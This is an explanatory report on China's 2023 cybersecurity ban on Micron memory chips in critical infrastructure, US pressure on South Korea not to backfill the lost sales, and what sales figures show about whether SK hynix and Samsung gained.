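# SK hynix and China's 2023 Ban on Micron Chips in Critical Infrastructure

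## What did China ban, and why Micron?

On 21 May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying products from Micron Technology, the largest American maker of memory chips. These operators run the computer systems behind sectors such as telecoms, energy, transport and finance. The CAC said that Micron's products endangered national security. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, were best placed to take the sales Micron lost in China.

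Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all make two kinds of memory, DRAM and NAND flash. DRAM is fast working memory that holds the data a processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. Servers, computers and phones all need it. NAND flash is storage memory, which keeps its contents without power and is used in solid-state drives and phones. The three companies dominate DRAM. Micron had more than 20 per cent of the world DRAM market in 2022 and more than 10 per cent of NAND, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Decoding Beijing's intentions behind Micron chip ban* (2023). China's producers are chiefly ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) in DRAM and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) in NAND. They were well behind in 2023, and CXMT still is. ChinaTechNews' *Micron Stock Dips 4% On Chinese Competitor's Breakthrough* (2026) cites an estimate that CXMT's technology trails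 the three leaders by two to three generations, although its production capacity is approaching Micron's.

Memory is close to a commodity. Manufacturers build most DRAM to shared technical standards, so a server company can routinely move an order from one of the three major manufacturers to another once it has tested the new supplier's modules. Switching to another company's processor would require it to redesign the machine. Triolo (2023), in *South Korea*, a study of Korean chipmakers' position between Washington and Beijing, notes that most memory reaches customers through distributors.

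### From notice to ruling

On the evening of 31 March 2023, the CAC announced that its Cybersecurity Review Office would examine the products Micron sold in China. It gave three reasons: protecting the infrastructure supply chain, guarding against hidden dangers in the products, and protecting national security. The notice was one sentence long apart from its formal closing, and DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, translated it in full.

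It also cited three legal bases. The National Security Law of 2015 gives the state a general power to review technology on security grounds. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 requires a review when infrastructure operators buy products that might affect national security. The Cybersecurity Review Measures, which the CAC and twelve other agencies last revised in December 2021, set out the procedure.

The CAC ruled 51 days later that Micron's products had failed the review and that operators should stop buying them. It said the products had serious network security problems that put the infrastructure supply chain at significant risk, according to Yang (2023), *China warns against Micron's cybersecurity risks*, in the state-run China Daily. Fortune's *China says U.S. chipmaker Micron's products pose 'significant security risks'* (2023) uses the milder translation "relatively serious".

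The CAC did not tell operators to remove Micron chips they already had, and it did not restrict other buyers. A Chinese phone maker could still order from Micron, and so could a foreign company assembling laptops in China for export. These other buyers were Micron's more important customers. Analysts quoted in Inquirer Business' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases* (2023) said that non-Chinese firms bought most of the Micron chips entering China, for products they manufactured there. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy therefore overstated the order's scope when it described a de facto ban on using Micron chips in China. RANE's *By Banning U.S. Chipmaker Micron, China Hits Back at Western Tech Restrictions* (2023) called the restrictions narrower than the blanket ban some had feared, but predicted that Chinese technology companies that wanted Beijing's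 support would phase Micron out anyway.

The scope of the order is unclear. The CAC did not name the operators it covers or specify which Micron products it meant, including whether a server containing a Micron module counts as one. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), the 2021 regulations on critical infrastructure cover important networks and information systems in sectors including water, public services, e-government and the defence industry. They also cover any other system whose failure or loss of data could gravely harm national security, the economy or the public interest. Each sector's regulator writes its own rules for identifying such systems and notifies the operators individually. A bank therefore knows whether it is covered, but the company that sells it servers may not, and Micron has no public list to check.

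Operators have good reason to be cautious because, under the same regulations, buying a product with possible security implications without the required review carries a fine of one to ten times the purchase price. The managers responsible also face fines. Triolo wrote that by November 2023 the CAC had still not clarified who was covered, and that many Chinese companies were asking their suppliers for products with no Micron components. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises company filings, still lists the order among Micron's regulatory risks, alongside revenue figures for 2025.

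### An unusual review

Most of the Measures describe a procedure quite different from what happened to Micron. Normally, an operator planning a purchase first judges whether the product could affect national security (Creemers and Webster, 2022, in *Translation*). If it could, the operator files with the Cybersecurity Review Office, enclosing the contract and an analysis of the risk. The operator must also get commitments from the supplier, including one not to cut off supply without reasonable grounds. The office has 10 working days to decide whether to review and then 30 for a preliminary review, with 15 more in complex cases. The other agencies have 15 days to respond. If they disagree, a special procedure follows, which generally takes up to 90 working days.

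A review of this kind covers one product in one use. In DigiChina's example, even if network hardware passes review for use in a slightly sensitive factory, an electricity grid operator would still need its own clearance to install the same equipment.

No operator had publicly asked for a review of Micron, and the office reviewed all the products the company sold in China at once. Article 16 of the Measures lets regulators start a review themselves, although DigiChina thought at the time that the Measures gave them no explicit way to do so. Any of the participating agencies can put forward a product that it believes affects national security, and the review goes ahead if the Central Commission for Cybersecurity and Informatization, the Communist Party body above the CAC, approves. The law firm WilmerHale judged in its alert *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* that the CAC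 had probably started the review itself, and believed it was the first of its kind against a foreign company. If the CAC did use Article 16, senior Party officials approved the choice of Micron before the review began.

Memory chips also don't fit neatly into the Measures' list of covered products, which includes servers, core network equipment and large-capacity storage devices. A solid-state drive fits easily, but a DRAM chip is covered only by the closing phrase about other important products.

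Before the Micron case, Chinese regulators had evidently been willing to act first and adjust the procedure afterwards. In July 2021 the CAC opened a review of DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, two days after DiDi listed its shares in New York. None of the triggers then in the Measures matched the case. Days later the CAC published a draft adding foreign listings to the rules, and in July 2022 it fined DiDi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. In Micron's case the regulators already had a usable rule, but the result was new. In April 2023 DigiChina had asked whether the system would keep distinguishing between products and uses or become a way to shut a supplier out of critical infrastructure altogether, and in May the CAC used it to shut Micron out.

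### The case for a security flaw

The reviewers may have found a real security flaw. Solid-state drives run their own internal software, which can have vulnerabilities, and the United States and other governments have scrutinised Huawei's equipment for comparable risks. The Measures also require reviewers to protect trade secrets and unpublished material, so they would be expected to withhold some details.

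But the CAC published no technical findings. Micron's chief financial officer, Mark Murphy, said shortly after the ruling that the company was still unclear about what the concerns were and had received no security complaints from customers (McDonald, 2023, *'This is economic coercion and is unacceptable'*). The remedy is also odd, because the CAC told operators only to stop buying more of Micron's chips. If the chips contained a flaw serious enough to threaten national security, operators would also need to know which of their installed machines to check or patch.

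The US Commerce Department responded that it opposed "restrictions that have no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023) and Lee and Goh's *China's Micron ban revives US trade tensions, fuels Asian chip rally* (2023). The department linked the ruling to recent Chinese raids on American firms. It had no published finding to rebut, so neither its denial nor the CAC's assertion settles the technical question.

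China defended the review mostly on procedural grounds. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that it followed the law and that such reviews "do not target specific countries or regions", McDonald reported. Experts quoted in *Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned*, an article in the state-run Global Times, also called it an individual case. But Mao also complained that Washington had restricted more than 1,200 Chinese companies without factual basis, and called that economic coercion.

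### Supply risk and retaliation

While the review was still under way, Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, offered a more interesting defence of it. Under the Measures, a product can be a security risk even if nothing is wrong with it, because Article 10 requires reviewers to consider the harm to infrastructure if supply stops, and specifically the danger of a stoppage for political, diplomatic or trade reasons. According to DigiChina, Hong connected the Micron review to the repeated changes in US export rules and the resulting shock to chip supply chains. An earlier DigiChina analysis had pointed out that this clause called into question any product whose supply chain falls under US jurisdiction.

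The worry has a basis. In April 2018 the US government cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American chips for breaking a sanctions settlement. ZTE stopped production and nearly went bankrupt. *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the episode as the turning point in Chinese chip policy. After what happened to ZTE, a Chinese official could reasonably want to keep American memory chips out of the power grid.

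Hong's reading has two weaknesses. It fits the March notice, which put supply-chain security first, better than the May ruling, in which the CAC blamed security problems in Micron's products. Second, Intel's and Qualcomm's chips fall under the same export rules, and a cut-off would be more dangerous because they are far harder to replace, yet the CAC left both companies alone. Washington can restrict Korean memory too, since US rules from 2020 required foreign suppliers to get a licence before selling many chips to Huawei. The supply clause gave the CAC a respectable legal ground for acting against an American supplier, but it doesn't explain why the CAC chose Micron.

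Most outside analysts saw the ban as retaliation. On 7 October 2022 the United States had restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the technology for making advanced chips, including memory. The controls applied to factories producing NAND with 128 or more layers or DRAM at about 18 nanometres or finer, and American toolmakers withdrew their staff from YMTC and CXMT. In December Washington added YMTC to the Entity List, which meant suppliers needed a licence to sell it covered American technology. Triolo states without qualification that China opened the Micron review in response to these two measures. WilmerHale and CSIS had reached much the same view before the ruling, and WilmerHale also pointed to Japan's announcement of its own export restrictions around the time the review began.

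There is a fair amount of circumstantial evidence that the ban was retaliation. The order of events fits, both sides targeted a memory maker, and Chinese officials had apparently never used this procedure on a foreign company before. The ruling's timing, during a G7 summit in Japan, is often cited too, but it is weaker evidence. Christopher Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Inquirer Business that the timing was no coincidence. He may be right, but a review announced on 31 March would ordinarily have been due to finish in May or June.

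Micron also had a poor reputation in China, where media portrayed it as lobbying for US restrictions and benefiting from them. DigiChina reported this claim without endorsing it, and WilmerHale called it speculation. Micron does lobby against Chinese competitors now. *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House in the middle* (Hess, 2026) describes Micron's campaign to stop Apple from buying CXMT memory for devices sold outside the United States. But that campaign came three years after the ban, so it doesn't show what Micron did in 2022 or what the CAC believed about it.

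### A target China could afford

Retaliation explains why Beijing would hit an American chip company, and memory's status as a commodity largely explains why it chose Micron. WilmerHale noted that China depended relatively little on Micron, and less on imported memory than on other imported chips. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy argues that restricting Qualcomm or Intel as well would have done China unbearable harm, and adds that Chinese buyers had been reducing their use of Micron well before the ban. Micron also had no major manufacturing base in China, as Fortune pointed out, so the ban put few local factory jobs at risk.

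Some saw this as a sign that China could now supply itself. *China's Micron Ban*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses the ruling alongside a planned $1.9 billion state investment in YMTC, announced in March 2023, and April reports that YMTC was making progress on advanced NAND with Chinese equipment. These developments might explain some confidence about storage, but they have little bearing on DRAM, which YMTC did not supply and where Micron's share was about twice as large. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy judged that Chinese output of both products was far below domestic demand and concluded that only Samsung and SK hynix could cover the shortfall.

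Beijing may have seen that as an advantage. CSIS suggested before the ruling that Micron's lost sales could be an incentive for South Korea to stay out of the American export controls, and the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy afterwards described a wedge between Washington and Seoul. Both are inferences from who stood to gain, and no Chinese official is on record saying so. American officials took the possibility seriously enough to raise it with Seoul before the CAC ruled.

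## What did Washington ask of South Korea, and how did Seoul and the chipmakers answer?

On 23 April 2023, four weeks before the CAC ruled, the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked South Korea to urge its chipmakers not to fill any gap in the Chinese market if Beijing banned Micron (reprinted by Today in the Markets as *US urges South Korea not to fill China shortfalls*). President Yoon Suk Yeol left for Washington the next day. The Korea Times' *US urges Korea not to fill chip shortfalls in China* called the trip the first state visit by a South Korean leader since 2011.

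Four unnamed people familiar with talks between the White House and Yoon's office told the newspaper that Washington wanted Seoul to encourage Samsung and SK hynix to hold back from increasing sales to China. The article describes no quota, deadline or penalty, and includes no Korean reply. *Don't help China with chip shortfall, Washington tells Seoul*, a Korea JoongAng Daily article carried online by Daum, described the request as a cap on sales, which is more definite than anything in the original report.

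One of the four said the Biden administration did not want China to be able to use Micron to influence American policy, and hoped to show Beijing that allies would help blunt that kind of pressure.

Neither government confirmed the story at the time. The US National Security Council would not discuss specifics but said the two administrations' cooperation included efforts to "address economic coercion". Yoon's office refused to comment on 24 April, according to Daum's *Samsung, SK under renewed pressure to join US chip battle against China* (2023), a Korea Herald article. South Korea's industry ministry declined to confirm the report a month later, wrote Park in *Samsung, hynix brace for fallout of China's restrictions on Micron*. On 27 April the US Department of Commerce published a joint statement by the two countries' commerce ministers that covers semiconductors and export controls but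 does not mention Micron. The omission is little evidence against the story, since governments are unlikely to use a communiqué to ask companies to turn away customers.

The report is still probably accurate in outline. The White House did not deny it when given the chance. When reporters asked a Korean vice-minister about it in May, he referred to "what the US tells us to do or not to do".

### A request without a rule

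Washington had published no rule to back the request. Apart from the licence rules for blacklisted customers such as Huawei, US export controls did not stop SK hynix from selling ordinary server DRAM to a Chinese bank. Ignoring the request would have been legal but politically risky, because the US exemption that let Samsung and SK hynix keep equipping their Chinese plants was due to expire in October 2023.

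According to the Financial Times, this was the first known time the United States had asked an ally to enlist its companies in countering China. KED Global's *S.Korea wary of tougher US anti-China moves for chipmakers* (2023) claimed more broadly that Washington had never before asked an ally for a specific step against China's chip industry. But the same article says that in 2019 the United States asked the Netherlands to stop ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, from selling its most advanced equipment to China.

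The Dutch case was about keeping a technology out of China. Washington had the same aim when it later asked Seoul to restrict exports of equipment and know-how for making advanced logic chips and DRAM (Fortune, 2024). A government can write such limits into its own export rules. In the Micron case, Washington could hardly argue that the chips were too dangerous for China to have, because Micron, an American company, had been selling the same kind to the same customers and wanted to continue. Washington was asking Korean companies to refuse lawful business so that a Chinese sanction would hurt China more and Micron less.

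### Seoul's answers

The South Korean government said almost nothing in public until the CAC ruled. On 22 May, the day after the ruling, vice trade minister Jang Young-jin told reporters that whether to fill the void left by Micron was "up to our companies" and that Samsung and SK hynix, as global businesses, would make their own judgment. Awesome Capital's *South Korea Says Its Chipmakers Can Fill Void After China Bans Micron* (2023), a blog post quoting the Financial Times, reported this as a statement that the two companies would fill the void, although Jang had said only that the decision was theirs.

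The government evidently disliked that reading. On 23 May it denied having given the companies a green light, according to *Korea walks fine line between US, China in chip war* (Park, 2023). On 25 May an official in Yoon's office told reporters that the ban was fundamentally an issue between the United States and China, and that Seoul would watch how the two negotiated and respond accordingly (*Presidential Office on China's Sanctions Against Micron*, Asia Business Daily).

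On 26 May trade minister Ahn Duk-geun met China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, at a trade conference in Detroit. The Chinese ministry announced that both sides had agreed to strengthen dialogue and cooperation on semiconductor supply chains. The Korean ministry did not mention chips in its statement. It said Ahn had asked China to stabilise supplies of key raw materials and give Korean companies a predictable business environment.

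Chea, in *China asks Korea for cooperation on semiconductor supply chains*, reported that the South Korean ministry made no formal comment on China's version. But an unnamed ministry official told Park that China had only raised the need for chip cooperation and that the ministers had reached no agreement. *China, South Korea agree to strengthen talks on chip industry* (Cao, Orr and Lee, 2023) quoted another unnamed source, who said the Korean side had suggested working-level talks covering all industries.

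So chips probably did come up, and the dispute is over whether Ahn agreed to anything. Even in the Chinese ministry's account, as relayed by Asia Business Daily's *China Extends Hand to Korea After US Conflict*, Ahn spoke only generally about trade and supply chains. Neither government's account contains a promise to supply Micron's former customers, though Beijing had an interest in making the meeting look like a step towards one and Seoul had the opposite interest. The next day Ahn was due at a meeting of an American-led economic group, also in Detroit. After that meeting, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that Washington "won't tolerate" the ban. *China's ban on Micron chips is 'economic coercion' and won't be tolerated* (Kim and Martin, 2023) reported that Washington and Beijing were both lobbying Seoul by then.

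That weekend Bloomberg reported that the Korean government would not encourage its memory companies to take Micron's market share. Its single unnamed source said that Seoul saw the ban as an attempt to divide South Korea and the United States. BusinessMirror, which carried the story, also included the government's statement that it had not yet announced a formal position. VOA's *China's Micron Chips Ban Is Litmus Test for South Korea* said Bloomberg had reported that South Korea would move away from supplying chips to China, a much bigger step than the source had described. On 30 May the foreign ministry told VOA that it would keep working to protect the interests of Korean companies.

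These positions are compatible. A government can leave a decision to companies without urging them to pursue a rival's customers, and it can deny approving their plans without forbidding them. But Washington had asked Seoul to encourage restraint, and no Korean official did so publicly. Declining to promote backfilling falls well short of that. The Bloomberg report comes closest to the American position, but it relies on one source. Officials may have said more to the companies in private.

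### What the companies said

Samsung and SK hynix both told the Korea Herald on 24 April that they had received no such request from the South Korean government. Their answer did not rule out direct contact with American officials or a later message from Seoul.

Two days later, SK hynix held its first-quarter earnings call after announcing a record operating loss of 3.4 trillion won, about $2.5 billion. Chief financial officer Kim Woo-hyun said the company was reviewing its future manufacturing operations in China, considering long-term geopolitical risk, market demand and efficiency. Kim said there was no particular change for now and that the company would try to extend its US exemption. Daum's *SK hynix suffers record loss in Q1, eyes recovery in Q2* (2023), the Korea Herald's account of the call, does not mention Micron.

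On the call, Park Myung-soo, the head of DRAM marketing, said that customers had begun asking whether SK hynix could supply them actively in the second quarter. He was talking about customers' reaction to production cuts at Samsung and other manufacturers, not about Chinese buyers preparing for a Micron ban. He said the customers were preparing for the second half of the year.

SK hynix also denied that week that it was selling its flash memory plant in Dalian, China, the South China Morning Post reported. The denial and Kim's remarks concerned where the company would make chips, not whether it would accept orders that Micron could no longer fill.

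After the ruling, representatives of Samsung and SK hynix told Kim, in *China's ban on Micron tests Washington-Seoul alliance*, that they had no official comment. Jo (2023), in *Is China feeling pressure from its own ban against Micron?*, got no answer about their production plans in China. On whether the CAC might review Korean products next, a Samsung source told the JoongAng Daily that Korean companies were "not in the same position as Micron", and an industry source said that SK hynix had received no scrutiny or warning from China.

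Changhan Lee, vice chair of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association, said that a chip plant takes five or ten years to break even, so losing predictability makes investment difficult. According to BusinessWorld's *China's Micron ban highlights chipmakers' dilemma as Sino-U.S. tensions grow*, Lee concluded that "in the long term, this won't help anybody".

The companies' silence does not show whether they decided to take over Micron's orders, because they had reason to hide a decision to accept them from Washington and a decision to refuse them from Chinese customers.

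Later statements give only indirect evidence of how the chipmakers answered. In September 2023, after Samsung chips turned up in Huawei phones, Samsung said that its firm policy was to follow US export regulations and that it had not traded with Huawei since the 2020 sanctions, according to Daum's *Samsung Electronics denies business ties with Huawei*. Samsung could answer plainly in that case because there was a published rule. In March 2024, SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, met China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, to discuss the company's development in China and cooperation on chip supply chains, according to the ministry's *Minister Wang Wentao met with SK Hynix CEO Kwak Noh-Jung*. The meeting shows that SK hynix had working relations with Beijing, but not whether it had taken any business from Micron.

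### Pressure from Congress

Some members of Congress wanted to make the request enforceable. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called on the Commerce Department to ensure that foreign memory companies operating in China did not use their US export licences to backfill Micron. He also asked South Korea to prevent backfilling (*Gallagher statement on Micron ban*, 2023).

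The licence proposal had an obvious gap. The US exemption covered American equipment going into SK hynix's and Samsung's plants in China, but both companies also make memory in South Korea and could have supplied Chinese customers from there without using the exemption.

On 1 June Gallagher and Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent Raimondo a letter that went further. They wrote that no memory plant, "whether in the PRC or elsewhere", should use American technology to help the action against Micron. Both Korean companies depend on American tools, so this would have covered their factories at home too. They cited Jang's position and argued that letting Korean companies replace Micron while they enjoyed American exemptions would send Beijing a dangerous signal and weaken the alliance.

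They also proposed using the Anti-Boycott Act of 2018, which makes it US policy to oppose boycotts that foreign countries impose on Americans and allows the government to bar US persons from exports that would support one. The law fits the Micron case poorly. If a Korean company sells more DRAM to a Chinese telecoms operator, it is the operator that is refusing to deal with Micron. Samsung and SK hynix are also not American companies, although they have US suppliers.

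McCaul and Gallagher acknowledged that nobody appeared to have used the law against Chinese coercion. They asked Raimondo whether it could bind "U.S. and other companies" and, if not, what amendments it would need. A Commerce Department spokesman said only that the department would respond through appropriate channels (Leonard, *'The time has come'*, 2023). That October, the department updated the authorisations for both companies' Chinese plants (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership*, 2023).

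### The case for holding back

The best argument for restraint is deterrence. Banning a commodity supplier does China little harm if two others step in at once. Micron would lose sales, Chinese buyers would barely notice, and Beijing would learn that it can do the same again, perhaps to a Korean company. If the other suppliers hold back, the ban does China some harm too.

Gallagher appealed to South Korea's own experience of Chinese coercion. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, was harsher, saying that Korean companies would destroy trust between the allies if they took advantage of China's attempt to punish the United States. In Asia Business Daily's *US Expert*, he also appealed to South Korea's self-interest. He believes China aims to drive one of the three big memory makers out of business, and that it could be SK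 hynix. If so, South Korea might soon lose any market share that SK hynix took from Micron.

Restraint would have put little pressure on China in the spring of 2023, however, because manufacturers had more memory than they could sell. DRAM prices had fallen by about 25 per cent in the first quarter. Zack Cooper, a former White House official at the American Enterprise Institute, thought the glut helped make Micron an easy target. He favoured a united front with Seoul but told Kim that the two allies had no mechanism for one and that the economic costs were real. South Korea would have borne most of those costs. Robert Rapson, formerly the second-ranking diplomat at the US embassy in Seoul, told VOA that South Korea would be entitled to seek some credit or offset in return for blocking backfilling. Neither the White House nor the two congressmen publicly offered one.

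### The case against

Korean critics objected first on grounds of commercial freedom and sovereignty. Baek's *Samsung, SK in dilemma over US pressure not to boost chip output* reports that Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of semiconductor engineering at Sangmyung University, complained that Washington was dragging the Korean government along. Kim Dae-jong, a business professor at Sejong University, compared the request to US trade pressure on Japan's chip industry in the 1980s. Some Americans were sympathetic. Dennis Wilder, who handled East Asia in George W. Bush's White House, told VOA that this was a business decision for the companies. He thought it far more important for Seoul to cooperate on very advanced chips and on keeping technology from the Chinese military.

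Troy Stangarone of the Korea Economic Institute doubted that Korean restraint would serve American aims. He argued that China might run short of chips for a while, but that restraint would help Chinese chipmakers expand in the long run. Some in the Korean industry expected Chinese chipmakers to gain regardless. An official quoted by Hwang (2023), in *Samsung, SK Hynix face collateral damage from Micron chip ban*, thought that infrastructure operators would replace Micron with YMTC and CXMT. Those two companies had limited output in 2023, so Stangarone's argument is stronger over several years than over several months.

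He also raised the danger of Chinese retaliation. After South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system, China curbed group tourism to the country and closed many shops owned by Lotte, the Korean conglomerate that had provided the land. Memory makers had more to lose, because about 40 per cent of South Korea's chip exports went to China. But Chinese manufacturers needed their products, which made them harder to punish, and Kim thought Beijing was unlikely to act against them.

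Beijing did not rule out reviewing South Korean companies. On 22 May, the Korean broadcaster KBS asked Mao Ning whether the CAC might do so, and she replied that foreign companies were welcome as long as they obeyed Chinese law (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on May 22, 2023*, 2023). The supply clause in the review rules would have given the CAC a possible basis for acting against a Korean company that limited supplies to Chinese customers at Washington's request.

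China objected to the American request from the start. On 24 April, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of coercing its allies and breaking market principles and trade rules. She hoped that "the government and business community of the country concerned" would do the right thing, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2023* (2023). Three days later, commerce ministry spokesperson Shu Jueting called the request "textbook bullying", Beijing Review's *China opposes U.S. deterring ROK chip exports to China* (2023) reported. The appeal to market principles sounds weak from a government that then banned Micron's chips from critical infrastructure, but Washington was asking a third country's companies to turn down legal trade.

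The Global Times made a more practical objection on 29 May. It argued that changing demand made it hard to tell which sales Micron had lost, so a ban on filling Micron's gap would limit Korean growth in China generally. The newspaper had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone trying to police backfilling would have had to work out which sales Micron had lost.

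## Did SK hynix and Samsung take the sales Micron lost?

SK hynix and Samsung probably took some of the sales Micron lost, but nobody can tell from the published figures how many. A sale by either company counts as backfilling only if Micron would have made it had the CAC not acted. Company accounts show what customers bought, but not what they would have bought without the ban. That is hard to guess because so much else was changing in the memory market in 2023 and 2024.

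Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, argued in July 2023 that SK hynix and Samsung often would not know whether they were taking Micron's sales. The Asia Business Daily's *US-China Tech Competition Battlefield* summarises his reasoning. The distributors that handle most memory hold stock before reselling it, and Chorzempa expected the market to improve in the second half of the year. A distributor that ordered more SK hynix DRAM that autumn might have been replacing Micron chips in a telecoms company's servers or stocking up for laptop makers, and SK hynix would have seen only a larger order. Triolo agreed, and predicted that Washington would not press the Korean companies unless Micron's position worsened quickly and clearer evidence emerged that they were benefiting.

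A ban on backfilling would also have needed a baseline. If negotiators had capped Korean sales at the level of early 2023, during a slump, the companies would have exceeded the cap as soon as the market recovered. A cap based on a boom year would have left them room to take many of Micron's orders. Freezing each company's market share might have worked better, but Chorzempa warned that chipmakers who agreed to this among themselves would risk antitrust suits, so governments would have had to impose the freeze. South Korea's finance ministry sponsored his report, and its conclusion suited Korean companies, but the practical difficulties are real.

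Suppliers can more easily tell why large customers are ordering when those customers buy directly, because a supplier knows when a server company is testing its modules. So many Chinese companies were asking for Micron-free products that some Korean salespeople must have known why new orders were arriving.

Memory makers have difficulty tracing where their chips go. In September 2023, people who took apart new Huawei phones found SK hynix DRAM and NAND inside. SK hynix said it had complied with the US rules on sales to Huawei and began an investigation. Triolo thought Huawei had apparently stockpiled the chips in about 2020, but might have bought some later through distributors without SK hynix's knowledge. SK hynix had to investigate how its chips reached a blacklisted customer, so it could not say which of its lawful sales had displaced Micron's.

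### What Micron stood to lose

Micron estimated the revenue at risk on 28 June 2023, in its *Fiscal Q3 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023). Companies headquartered in mainland China and Hong Kong provided about a quarter of its worldwide revenue, including sales through distributors, and Micron thought about half of that was at risk. That is about 12.5 per cent of worldwide revenue. Micron took in $15.54 billion in the fiscal year that ended on 31 August 2023 (Micron, *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook*, 2023), so the business at risk was worth roughly $1.9 billion a year.

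This sum is only an illustration, because Micron was estimating a risk, not counting cancelled orders. The sum also depends on the year used. Fiscal 2023 was a very bad year for memory makers. Micron's revenue had been almost twice as high the year before, and the same percentage of that figure is $3.8 billion. Micron did report that infrastructure operators or government representatives had contacted several of its customers, including phone makers, about their future use of its products. Official pressure was therefore reaching beyond the order's formal scope within weeks.

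Micron expected the ban to hurt it more in the first half of fiscal 2024, which began in September 2023, than over the summer. It also said it aimed to keep its worldwide share of both DRAM and NAND. To do that, it would have had to make up its lost Chinese sales elsewhere, partly by taking sales from SK hynix and Samsung. Either Korean company could therefore have taken sales from Micron in China and lost sales to it elsewhere, with little change in its total.

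### Leaving China's data centres

Micron's revenue from mainland China rose by about 40 per cent in the fiscal year after the ban, then fell by 13 per cent the next year. It was $3.05 billion in fiscal 2024 and $2.64 billion in fiscal 2025, according to *Micron Technology, Inc. (MU)*, Stock Analysis' table of the company's financial results. Micron's worldwide revenue rose by almost half in fiscal 2025, to $37.38 billion, according to the company's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025). Mainland China's share of Micron's revenue fell from about 14 per cent in fiscal 2023 to 12 per cent in fiscal 2024 and 7 per cent in fiscal 2025.

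The decline in fiscal 2025 is the better evidence that Micron was losing business in China, since its sales there fell while growing fast elsewhere. But Micron may have preferred to sell its chips to higher-paying AI customers in other countries.

In October 2025 two people briefed on the decision told Reuters that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because the business had not recovered from the ban. Reuters' *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban* (2025) adds that Micron would keep selling to Chinese car and phone companies, and to two Chinese customers with large data centre operations abroad, one of them the computer maker Lenovo.

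Micron responded the same day in its *Statement on Data Center Business in China* (2025). It acknowledged that the CAC's decision had affected its data center business in China and said it still provided DRAM and NAND to customers there, but it neither confirmed nor denied the withdrawal. Reuters' account is probably right, since Micron had an obvious opportunity to correct it.

By then Micron had missed a boom in Chinese data centre investment. Reuters reviewed Chinese government procurement documents, which cover only part of the market, and found that investment rose ninefold in 2024, to 24.7 billion yuan (about $3.4 billion). Micron's 2023 estimate of its losses was a share of the sales it already had. The orders it would have won later, as Chinese data centres expanded, might have been worth a good deal more.

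Reuters also wrote that Micron had made $3.4 billion, or 12 per cent of its revenue, in mainland China in its last business year. Those numbers are hard to reconcile with Micron's accounts. Fiscal 2025 had ended seven weeks before the Reuters report, and $3.4 billion is 9 per cent of that year's revenue. The 12 per cent matches fiscal 2024, but Stock Analysis puts that year's figure at $3.05 billion. Stock Analysis excludes Hong Kong, which might account for some of the difference. The gap between $3.4 billion and the one-quarter share of revenue that Micron reported in June 2023 does not measure Micron's loss, because the earlier figure included Hong Kong companies.

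Micron told investors in its fiscal 2025 annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025), that the ban had harmed its ability to compete "in China and elsewhere", but did not put a dollar figure on the harm there. Its total revenue has since risen sharply, reaching $133.19 billion in fiscal 2026, according to 박 (2026), *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*. Duprey (2026), in *Micron Has $14.6 Billion in China-Linked Revenue*, gives a much larger China figure than the earlier ones, but notes that Micron's management describes its exposure to China as fading. If the $14.6 billion is for fiscal 2026, it is about 11 per cent of total revenue. But "China-linked" could cover many sales that a mainland China figure leaves out, and the increase does not show that infrastructure operators have resumed buying from Micron.

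### Korean sales in China

The downturn had left the industry with enough spare capacity to cover any shortfall from the ban, as The Diplomat (2023) noted. SK hynix's and Samsung's sales in China rose steeply in 2024.

Sales by Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese chip-selling subsidiaries are a better measure of memory sales than Samsung's total exports to China, which rose from 42.3 trillion won in 2023 to 64.9 trillion in 2024. Those exports include phones, televisions and displays, although TechNode (2025) reports that most were chips. TrendForce's *Samsung & SK Hynix Post Strong 2024 Sales in China* (2025) gives subsidiary sales for both companies, and the table sets them beside worldwide revenue and Micron's results. The 2023 figure for SK hynix's Wuxi unit and the fiscal 2023 figure for Micron in China are calculated from the reported growth rates.

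| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's Shanghai chip sales unit | 15.6 trillion won | 30.1 trillion won | +93% |
| SK hynix's Wuxi sales unit | about 8.0 trillion won | 13.1 trillion won | +64% |
| SK hynix worldwide | 32.8 trillion won | 66.2 trillion won | +102% |
| Micron in mainland China (fiscal years) | about $2.2 billion | $3.05 billion | +40% |
| Micron worldwide (fiscal years) | $15.5 billion | $25.1 billion | +62% |

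Micron's fiscal year ends about four months before the Korean companies' year, and the companies define China sales differently, so small differences between the rows mean little. But Micron's sales in China grew 40 per cent in a year despite the official ban, so the market must have been recovering strongly, and much of the Korean companies' growth would have happened without the ban.

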